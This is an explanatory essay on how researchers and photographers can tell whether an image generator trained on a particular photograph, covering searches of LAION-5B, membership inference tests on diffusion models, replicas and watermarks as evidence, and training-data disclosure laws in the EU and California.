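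*Understanding (Un)Intended Memorization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) distinguishes intended from unintended memorization by what the user asked for. It treats a likeness of Elon Musk as intended if the prompt names him, and the light bulbs that a generator adds to pictures about ideas as unintended. On this view, a near-replica of McCurry's portrait is a reasonable answer to "Steve McCurry's Afghan Girl" but a failure for an illustrator who types "afghan girl" because she needs a picture of a schoolchild in Kabul. It could also expose her to a copyright claim over a photograph she may never have seen.

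It seems best to treat memorisation and knowledge as separate questions. Researchers can test whether a model has memorised a photograph by measuring its outputs. Whether an output counts as knowledge depends on the request and on whether the model can do anything else with the picture. For example, a model has learned something about the flag-raising on Iwo Jima, and not just Joe Rosenthal's photograph of it, if it can show the event from behind or ten seconds earlier, with the right number of men and the right terrain.

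Artists can also push a generator towards the unfamiliar view on purpose. In *The Second Gaze*, Ganbrood presents a 2025 portrait of Sharbat Gula, the girl in McCurry's photograph, from a shifted angle and insists that it "is not a replica". It might do well on De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's recognition and reuse scores, since it is recognisable and new. But Ganbrood made it to criticise the original's power "to consume and define the person it captures", and neither score reflects what Sharbat Gula might think of another version of her face.

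## Searching an open dataset for a photograph

LAION-5B lists only the web addresses and captions of images, so nobody can check it for *Migrant Mother* by browsing the pictures. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* points out that one has to follow the links to see what the dataset contains. A searcher can look for a web address, words in the captions, a file's hash or a similar embedding, but each method misses copies that another finds.

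### Four ways to look up a picture

A search by web address lists every entry whose address belongs to a given site. It is exact, needs only the published tables, and suits a photographer whose work appears mostly on one website. For a famous photograph, it finds only copies on sites the searcher thinks to try. It can miss copies even on those sites, because the address is that of the picture file, not the page that shows it. In the 12 million entries that Willison examined, 241,632 pictures came from the server where Shopify stores files for the shops it hosts. A search for a shop's own domain would miss these pictures.

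A caption search finds entries whose text contains the query. It is fast and needs little storage. Willison's database took up 3.9 gigabytes and answered most queries in about 20 milliseconds. A search for the exact phrase "Migrant Mother" would find the history teacher's copy, along with restagings and book reviews. It would miss the same photograph captioned "Great Depression lesson" or with its title in another language.

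Searching by file hash finds every byte-identical copy of a photograph, whatever its caption or address. In early 2023 LAION computed hashes for the pictures in LAION-5B using MD5 and SHA-1, which are older than SHA-256. LAION (2024) describes identifying suspect entries by comparing these hashes with more than 16 million from child-protection organisations, without anyone opening a link. The method therefore also works for links that died after LAION computed the hashes.

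Searching by file hash misses many matches. LAION received 3,114 hashes from the Stanford report, presumably of files found through LAION-5B itself, and only 1,714 entries matched. LAION does not explain the gap. Some files may have disappeared before LAION computed its hashes, and some servers may recompress a picture each time they send it, which would change its hash.

Perceptual hashes tolerate resizing and recompression, but LAION did not publish them with the dataset, so a searcher has to download the images before hashing them. The Stanford report *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* combined perceptual hashes with file hashes, embedding searches and classifiers.

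An embedding search, also called a nearest-neighbour search, returns the entries whose CLIP embeddings are closest to that of a text or a picture. LAION's searches used the open-source software clip-retrieval. Ecosyste.ms' *clip-retrieval*, which reproduces the software's documentation, shows that each result has an address, a caption and a similarity score. In the documentation's example, the query "an image of a cat" returns a kitten with a score of 0.24, a normal score for text compared with a picture. Picture queries score much higher. PetaPixel's *You Can Now Check if Your Photos Were Used to Train AI* (2022) reports a match with "97% similarity" when its writer uploaded one of his own published photographs to a search site.

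Searching by image embedding is the best method for a photograph with useless captions, and it finds copies despite many crops and colour changes. But it also returns different pictures with the same content, and it can miss some real copies because searching billions of embeddings requires compressing them.

### Which tools still work

Three public tools once let anyone search LAION's data in a web browser. The best known, Have I Been Trained, came from Spawning, a group of artists who wanted people to be able to keep their work out of training data. It launched in September 2022 with searches by keyword and by uploaded picture, according to The Decoder's *A new website makes AI training images searchable*. Fernández's *‘Have I Been Trained?’ Is a Site That Helps You Find Out* also lists a search by web domain, which was added later.

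LAION ran its own search page using clip-retrieval. LAION's *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023) announced a new index of LAION-5B, built with a larger CLIP model, which users could query online or download and run themselves.

The third tool was the browser that Willison built with the technologist Andy Baio in 2022. It searched only captions and covered 12 million entries, about 0.5 per cent of the 2.3 billion pairs on which Stable Diffusion was first trained. By the earlier estimate, *A Man on the Moon* has about 87 entries in the English part of LAION-5B. If the browser's entries were a random sample, there would be a 63 per cent chance that they included none of the 87. The sample was not random, because software had chosen the images for their looks. Even so, failing to find a famous photograph there was very weak evidence that it was missing from the full dataset.

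Most of this ended in December 2023, when LAION took down the datasets and every derivative it knew of. LAION (2023) called the step temporary and urged people who had copies to delete or clean them. Willison's browser was gone by the next day. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) reports that LAION's search page was also inaccessible by June 2025. The code still runs on a user's own machine, though.

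Have I Been Trained was still available, or available again, in March 2025, when van Noord and Garcia used it to search LAION-5B. A catalogue entry, *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, gives September 2025 as the date of its latest update but describes the site as under maintenance. The site may have reopened since, but in late 2026 readers can't count on finding a public page that searches the whole dataset.

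The tables are available again as Re-LAION-5B. LAION distributes the English part as 467 gigabytes of files to people who share their contact details, and anyone with enough disk space can search them by web address or caption. The less strict of the two versions drops entries that have an estimated probability above 0.95 of being unsafe and also contain suspicious words. The stricter version drops every entry above 0.45, so it could well be missing *Accidental Napalm*.

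Embedding searches are harder to arrange. The database company ClickHouse offers 100 million of LAION-5B's embeddings, 1.7 per cent of the total, for testing its software. Searching all of Re-LAION-5B would probably require downloading the pictures and computing the embeddings again. According to the clip-retrieval documentation, one consumer graphics card handles about 1,400 pairs a second, so 5.5 billion pairs would take about 46 days after the download.

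### A search for *Migrant Mother*

A researcher with the original tables and a working clip-retrieval index, as many had before the withdrawal, can search using a clean scan of the photograph. The default settings don't suit this search because they return 40 results, merge duplicates, and remove pictures that the safety and violence detectors flag. She can request 1,000 results instead and turn off deduplication and both filters.

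Next she searches the captions for "Migrant Mother", "Dorothea Lange", "Florence Owens Thompson" (the sitter), and the title in several other languages. She merges the two lists by identification number, so that an entry found twice counts once, and downloads every file that still exists.

She then compares each file with the scan using SSCD, the copy-detection network. The candidates below are invented, but the scores are plausible ones.

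| Candidate | Caption | SSCD score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's file | "Migrant Mother by Dorothea Lange, 1936" | 0.96 | copy |
| Colourised version on a blog | "Great Depression lesson" | 0.83 | copy |
| Slide with the photograph on its left half | "The New Deal" | 0.61 | copy |
| Another picture Lange took of the family that day | "Migrant Mother" | 0.48 | not a copy |
| Restaging with an actress | "Migrant Mother" | 0.35 | not a copy |
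| Dead link | "Dorothea Lange, Migrant Mother" | none | unresolved |

A quick look is enough for pictures scoring above 0.75, the threshold that developers of one training dataset used, but the searcher has to examine each picture that scores lower. A threshold of 0.55 would sort the five files in the table correctly, but it would reject a slide on which the photograph fills only a quarter of the space, since such copies typically score about 0.22. Counting captions that contain the title would give the wrong total, because the four that do belong to one copy, two pictures that are not copies and a dead link.

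 Counting captions would therefore give the wrong total.

Suppose a researcher confirms 60 copies of a photograph through a caption search and 80 through an image search, with 48 on both lists. She has found 60 + 80 − 48 = 92 entries. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many she missed. The image search found 48 of the 60 copies the caption search found, or 80 per cent. If it found 80 per cent of all copies, there are 100 in total, and about eight are missing from both lists. The true number is probably higher, because both methods favour clean, full-frame copies, which tend to have good captions as well.

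Dead links need a separate count. If a vanished file's stored hash matches that of a confirmed copy, the researcher can count the entry as a copy. Otherwise she can try the Internet Archive, though it had a record of only 23 per cent of the addresses in the test described earlier. If 25 entries with the right caption remain unresolved, she should report 92 confirmed copies and up to 25 more.

### How a search misleads

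Van Noord and Garcia got false negatives when they searched Have I Been Trained for the 26 iconic photographs, all of which they had verified were in LAION-5B. They used the same titles and descriptions that they gave to the image generators, and measured the average CLIP similarity between the results and the original. Titles scored 0.67. Descriptions scored 0.17 because many returned no results, which counted as zero. If the successful descriptions scored as well as the titles, only about a quarter of the 26 returned anything. Even adding "A photograph of" to the titles lowered their score to 0.54.

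Van Noord and Garcia suspect that the site compared the query with the words in the captions. If so, each added word would make a match less likely, and hardly anyone captions Lange's photograph "destitute mother with her children". Someone who searched for that phrase and got no results could easily have concluded that the photograph was not in the dataset.

Clip-retrieval tends to produce false matches because it returns the nearest pictures it can find, however different they are from the photograph. A page of worried mothers in black and white doesn't show that the dataset contains *Migrant Mother* until someone compares them with the original. The default filters can also hide a photograph that is present. The violence detector might remove every copy of *Saigon Execution*, and merging duplicates could make a hundred copies of *Migrant Mother* look like one.

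### Lapine's medical photographs

The artist Lapine found her medical photographs in LAION-5B by searching with a picture. According to PetaPixel's *Shocked Artist Finds Private Medical Photos in AI Training Data Set* (2022), she uploaded a recent photo of herself to Have I Been Trained and saw before-and-after pictures that her doctor had taken in 2013. Searching the captions for her name would have found nothing because it was not attached to the pictures, and she could not have searched by URL because she did not know where they were.

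Lapine was somewhat lucky to find her photograph, because CLIP embeddings reflect a picture's general content and are not designed to recognise faces. A nine-year-old clinical photograph might have ranked far below portraits of strangers. Other people's medical photographs are easier to find by accident. The Decoder notes that searching for the names of diseases brings them up, and Ars Technica came across thousands while looking for Lapine's.

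Finding a picture did not guarantee its removal. LAION said it would process a deletion request only if the entry linked the picture to identifying data such as a name or address, and Lapine's did not. Fortune (2024) reports that Human Rights Watch found at least 170 links to pictures and personal details of Brazilian children, which it considered a large undercount. LAION did later remove the matching entries from the revised dataset.

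### What a result establishes

How informative a search result is depends on how likely the photograph was to be listed before the search. Consider a search that finds a listed photograph 80 per cent of the time and never reports one that is absent. If a famous photograph has a 99 per cent chance of being listed, an empty result lowers that chance only to 95 per cent, so the search probably missed it. A family photograph on five web pages starts at 0.6 per cent, and an empty result lowers that to about 0.1 per cent. A confirmed match changes the estimate far more for a private picture than for *Migrant Mother*.

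A confirmed entry in the original LAION-5B shows that LAION's software downloaded a file from the listed address and that the image and its caption passed the filters. If the link was dead when the searcher tried it, the caption alone is weaker evidence that the file was the photograph. A search of Re-LAION-5B that finds nothing does not rule out that the photograph was in the 2022 version.

The number of entries also affects how likely it is that a model trained on the photograph. The first stage of Stable Diffusion's training drew about 21 per cent of the English entries, so if the draw was random, a picture with two English entries had a 38 per cent chance of being used at that stage. If, for example, 37 of the researcher's 92 copies of *Migrant Mother* are in the English part, the chance that this stage skipped all of them is 0.79^37, or about one in 6,000. Finding many copies is therefore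 strong evidence that the model trained on the photograph, but finding a single copy is not. Finding none does not rule out training, because the developer may have obtained the picture from another source.

These calculations work only for models whose developers named LAION as a source. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) contrasts the early versions of Stable Diffusion with version 3.5, whose model card mentions only "a wide variety of data", including synthetic and filtered public data. For version 3.5, a match in LAION-5B shows that the photograph was on the open web with a usable caption, so the developer could also have found it there.

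## Inferring from a model whether it was trained on a photograph

Most developers of current image generators keep their training data private, so nobody outside can search it for *Migrant Mother*. An outsider can still estimate whether the photograph was in the data by testing how the finished model handles it, a method called membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on classifiers trained by Google's and Amazon's commercial services. They were concerned about privacy, since the mere presence of someone's record in a hospital dataset can reveal something about that person.

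### Loss thresholds and comparison models

A diffusion model estimates the noise in a picture, and the squared error of its estimate is called the loss. Training reduces the loss on the training pictures, so the loss should be lower on those than on pictures the model wasn't trained on. The simplest test is to add known noise to a photograph, measure the loss, and classify the photograph as training data if the loss is below a fixed threshold.

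A single loss threshold works badly because some pictures are easier for a model than others. A photograph of a plain blue sky may have a low loss even if the model never trained on it, and a crowded street scene may have a high loss even if it did.

The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, deals with this by calibrating the test separately for each picture. The tester trains a set of comparison models, each on a random half of a dataset, so that about half of them train on the picture in question. The tester then measures the picture's loss in every comparison model and fits one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on it and another to the losses from models that did not. Suppose the two curves have averages of 0.040 and 0.060, and both have a standard deviation of 0.008. A loss of 0.044 in the model under investigation is half a standard deviation from the first average and two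 from the second. That loss is about 6.5 times as probable under the first curve, so the test classifies the picture as part of the training set.

Nasr and colleagues tried LiRA on 16 small diffusion models, each trained on half of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures. The result depended on how much noise they added, because the models estimated very light noise well and very heavy noise badly whether or not they had trained on the picture. At a fairly light level, 100 on a scale of 1,000, the test found 71 per cent of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. Averaging the loss over repeated draws of noise and over mirrored versions of the picture helped most when fewer false positives were allowed. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it raised the share of training pictures found from 7 to 44 per cent.

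### Results on large generators

These small models process each picture hundreds of times or more during training, while a large generator processes most of its pictures only a few times. LiRA is also too expensive for a large generator. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues estimate in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* that training Stable Diffusion once costs about $600,000. LiRA needs dozens of such models, and three dozen would cost more than $21 million.

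Dubiński and colleagues therefore used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to test methods that need less computation. They took members from the model's English training data and non-members from the part of LAION-5B with captions in other languages, which had been machine-translated into English. They threw out about 75 per cent of the candidate non-members because a similar picture appeared in the English part. A simple classifier could also tell the translated captions from the original English ones with 90 per cent accuracy, so the researchers selected members whose captions resembled the translated ones, until a classifier did little better than guessing.

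On this fairer comparison, the best method found 2.51 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, where guessing would find 1 per cent. That method needs access to the model's weights. A method that needs only the ability to type prompts, generating a picture from the caption and comparing it with the original, found 0.35 per cent, worse than guessing. When the researchers trained the same model further on 633 pictures of Pokémon characters, one method found 99.5 per cent of them.

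Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, explain why many published tests look better than they are. Some use models trained on a small dataset for hundreds of passes. Others take training images from LAION and non-training images from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and software can largely separate those two groups by their CLIP embeddings without using the model being tested. *Noise Aggregation Analysis Driven by Small-Noise Injection* (2025) still uses that pairing, yet its method does noticeably worse on Stable Diffusion than on small models.

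Newer methods do somewhat better by changing the caption instead of the picture. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword a picture's caption, change its style, or swap some of the objects it mentions. They generated ten pictures from each version and measured how closely the best ones resembled the original. If the model trained on the picture, it should still produce something similar when the caption changes slightly. On four versions of Stable Diffusion, from 1.2 to 3.5, the test identified between 14 and 18 per cent of the training pictures at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

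The method needs only prompts, so Qi and colleagues also ran it on DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, where it beat an earlier method. Those results are hard to interpret. Nobody outside the companies knows whether these models trained on the supposed members, which came from LAION's English data. The non-members were pictures posted to Flickr since the start of 2025, so the test may partly have detected how recent a picture was. The researchers filtered the two groups to make them alike, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 two older tests ranked members above non-members only 42 and 35 per cent of the time. A test that detects nothing should get about 50 per cent, so the groups probably still differed in some way unrelated to training.

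Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, add noise to a picture and compare the model's estimate of that noise under the picture's own caption with its estimates under other captions. Suppose the true noise at one pixel is 1.0 and the estimate under the picture's own caption is 0.7. If another caption gives 0.9, a small step towards that estimate would reduce the error. If it gives 0.5, a small step would increase the error. Training has already reduced the error for pictures in the training set under their own captions, so they should have less room for improvement.

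This method worked well on models that the researchers had trained further on small datasets. On the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, it ranked a member above a non-member 60 per cent of the time, and it found 10.1 per cent of members while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of non-members. Cha and colleagues also ran the method of Qi and colleagues on that model. It ranked the member higher 57 per cent of the time, compared with the 66 per cent that Qi and colleagues had reported, so results for a single method can evidently vary a good deal with the set-up.

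Testing many pictures together is much easier than testing one. Qi and colleagues could tell sets of 30 members from sets of 30 non-members more than 95 per cent of the time. At their rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the test would flag an average of 1.5 of 30 non-members and 4.7 of 30 members. A photographer with a large archive on one website can therefore get a more reliable answer than someone asking about a single picture. Even so, a positive result for the archive would be weak evidence about its one famous photograph, which could have come from thousands of other sites.

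### Why famous photographs are the hardest case

Nasr and colleagues found that the pictures hardest to detect in CIFAR-10 were all duplicates. If a dataset contains the same picture twice, a model that trained without one of the files may still have trained on the other. Nasr and colleagues call membership "ill-defined" for such pictures.

A famous photograph is an extreme case of this problem. Suppose a dataset has 100 near-identical files of *Migrant Mother*, and a tester uses LiRA to find out whether a model trained on the history teacher's copy. Each comparison model trains on a random half of the data, so it sees about 50 of the 100 files whether or not the teacher's is among them. The bell curves for models trained with and without the teacher's copy are therefore practically the same, and the loss gives almost no evidence about whether the model trained on it.

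The tester could instead ask whether the model was trained on any copy of the photograph. That question has a clear answer, and repeated copies should increase the difference in loss. But the comparison models would have to be trained without any copy, including crops, slides and memes, and only the developer could arrange that.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests also often report pictures very similar to a training picture as members of the training set. A positive result for *Migrant Mother* could therefore arise because the model was trained on another picture that Lange took of the family that day.

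Nobody can easily measure the error rate for famous photographs either, because that requires famous photographs on which the model did not train. The test by Dubiński and colleagues removed likely duplicates from its non-members, which would have excluded nearly every iconic photograph. A picture that became famous after the developer collected its data, such as Evan Vucci's photograph of Trump in Butler, is a non-member, but it shows people, clothes and events from a later period, so the model's response to it is a poor guide to its response to a picture from 1936.

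### How much a result changes the odds

As with a dataset search, a test adds little when the answer is already fairly certain. Suppose each of 10,000 obscure photographs has a 1 per cent chance of having been in the training data, and a test has the rates that Nasr and colleagues got on small models. About 100 of the photographs were in the data, and the test correctly identifies 71 of them. It also wrongly gives a positive result for 99 of the other 9,900. A positive result therefore raises the chance that a photograph was in the data from 1 per cent to about 42 per cent (71 of 170).

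If 10,000 iconic photographs each have a 99 per cent chance of having been in the training data, about 9,900 are members and 100 are not. The test misses 29 per cent of the members, or 2,871, and correctly gives a negative result for 99 of the non-members. Of the 2,970 photographs with a negative result, 2,871 are members, so a negative result lowers the chance only from 99 per cent to about 97 per cent.

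The table compares these figures with the rates that Qi and colleagues got on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the test found 15.8 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The middle row uses the earlier estimate that *The Founding of the PRC* had about a one-in-four chance of being used in the first stage of Stable Diffusion's training.

| Chance before the test | Small models, positive result | Small models, negative result | Stable Diffusion 1.4, positive result | Stable Diffusion 1.4, negative result |
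|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 0.3% | 3% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 96% | 9% | 51% | 23% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 97% | 99.7% | 98.9% |

On the real generator, a positive result for the obscure photograph still leaves a 97 per cent chance that the model never trained on it. The test is most useful for pictures like *The Founding of the PRC*, whose presence in the training data is already uncertain, but even then a positive result puts the chance that the model trained on the picture at only about a half.

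### The case against membership tests as proof

The table assumes that the false-positive rate is known. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that it is never known for a commercial model. To show a judge that a result would be unlikely if the developer had not used the photograph, one would need to know how the same model would behave if trained without it, which means retraining the model on data that only the developer has.

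Testing the model on pictures it certainly never processed is no substitute, because these are usually newer or different in kind. Publishing a work also changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model whose developer removed the text of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model would still learn the name Harry Potter from reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia. Similarly, a model trained on everything except Korda's photograph of Che Guevara would learn the face from Jim Fitzpatrick's poster, and a test might well wrongly identify the photograph as training data.

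This argument is convincing for anyone who has to prove a case in court. It matters less to a researcher who wants a rough estimate, since an imperfect test can still provide a little evidence.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as sound. The first is a canary, a random code that the owner hides in a work before publishing it. Suppose a news agency picks one of 1,000 possible codes at random and publishes it with an article. If the model never trained on the code, its ranking of the 1,000 codes doesn't depend on which one the agency picked, so the chance that the code ranks in the top ten is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1 per cent. The second is an imperceptible statistical watermark that the owner adds to the data. Both must be added before publication, so neither can help with a photograph that has already been on the web for twenty years. The third is getting the model to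 reproduce the work.

### What a replica proves

Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance of a false alarm in this case as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of equally plausible outputs. Countless different portraits would fit the name "Ann Graham Lotz", so a model that returns her Wikipedia photograph almost pixel for pixel must have trained on it. A long prompt that specifies the pose, clothes and lighting leaves fewer plausible outputs, so a resemblance is weaker evidence, as with the re-creations of *Afghan Girl* described earlier.

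Nasr and colleagues looked for prompts that keep producing the same picture, a method that can be very reliable. They ranked 50 replicas above the first false alarm.

A replica of *Migrant Mother* proves that the model trained on some copy of the photograph, or on something that reproduces it closely. It doesn't show whether the file came from the Library of Congress, a newspaper or a teacher's web page. Details in the replica sometimes narrow the possibilities. If a generator reproduced Korda's picture with the palm tree and the second man, it must have trained on the full frame instead of the famous crop. The source may not matter to a photographer who objects to any use of the picture, but an agency that accuses a company of scraping its website needs evidence that the file came from there.

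Some newer generators accept pictures as input or can search the web, so a near-perfect copy of *Afghan Girl* may come from a file that the system has just looked up. The tester has to switch these functions off or use a version without them.

The absence of a replica proves very little, since Stable Diffusion reproduced hardly any of even its most duplicated training pictures.

### Attribution scores and visible watermarks

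Attribution scores are much weaker evidence than replicas. The detector that van Noord and Garcia used seemed to respond mainly to what a picture shows, so a high score for *Tank Man* may mean only that the generated image shows a man in front of tanks.

A visible watermark in a generated picture can indicate the source of the training images, which a replica usually can't. Stable Diffusion has produced pictures with a distorted version of the Getty Images watermark, and Getty used examples in its lawsuits against the developer. A model learns such a mark because it is the same in thousands of otherwise different pictures, so its appearance is strong evidence that the training data included many Getty previews. It doesn't identify any particular preview, because the model can put the mark on an invented scene, such as a football match that never took place. The previews also may not have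 been scraped from Getty's own site, since copies circulate on other websites.

### Disclosure rules

The simplest way to find out would be for the developer to say whether it used the photograph, but current laws require only general descriptions. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has obliged developers of general-purpose models, including large image generators, to publish a summary of their training content. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, the summary names large public datasets and lists the web domains that supplied the most material, but does not list individual pictures. A photographer could learn from it that a site showing her work was among the most heavily scraped, or that the developer used LAION-5B, which she could then search.

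California's AB 2013 has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022. It sets out 12 disclosure topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). OpenAI's disclosure groups its data under broad headings such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. These headings are too general to show whether a particular photograph was used, though a collection period can rule out photographs taken after it ended.

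Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block even this limited disclosure. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. California replies that the law requires only high-level facts about a product. In March 2026, a district judge refused to suspend the law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime.

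Another Californian bill, AB 412, would have been much more useful to photographers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), it would have required developers to document the copyrighted material they used and give copyright holders a way to find out whether a model had been trained on their work. The bill could have covered *Afghan Girl*, but not *Migrant Mother*, which is in the public domain.

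In *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible*, republished by Techdirt, Mullin (2026) argued against the bill for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Mullin points out that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works and that copyright information on the web is often missing or impossible to verify. This is a strong objection to making developers identify every copyrighted work in advance, but a weaker one to making them answer a single request, because the owner supplies the picture and the developer can search its own data for copies with the methods described earlier. Developers who did not keep their training data could not do this search.

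The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026) did not pass. A committee held it back on 13 August, and the legislative session ended on 31 August, so its supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

For now, a photographer who wants a definite answer about one picture probably has to sue. A US court can order a developer to let the photographer's experts inspect its training data, where they could search for the picture. In its letter opposing AB 412, EFF (2026) counts more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the US, most of them over training data.
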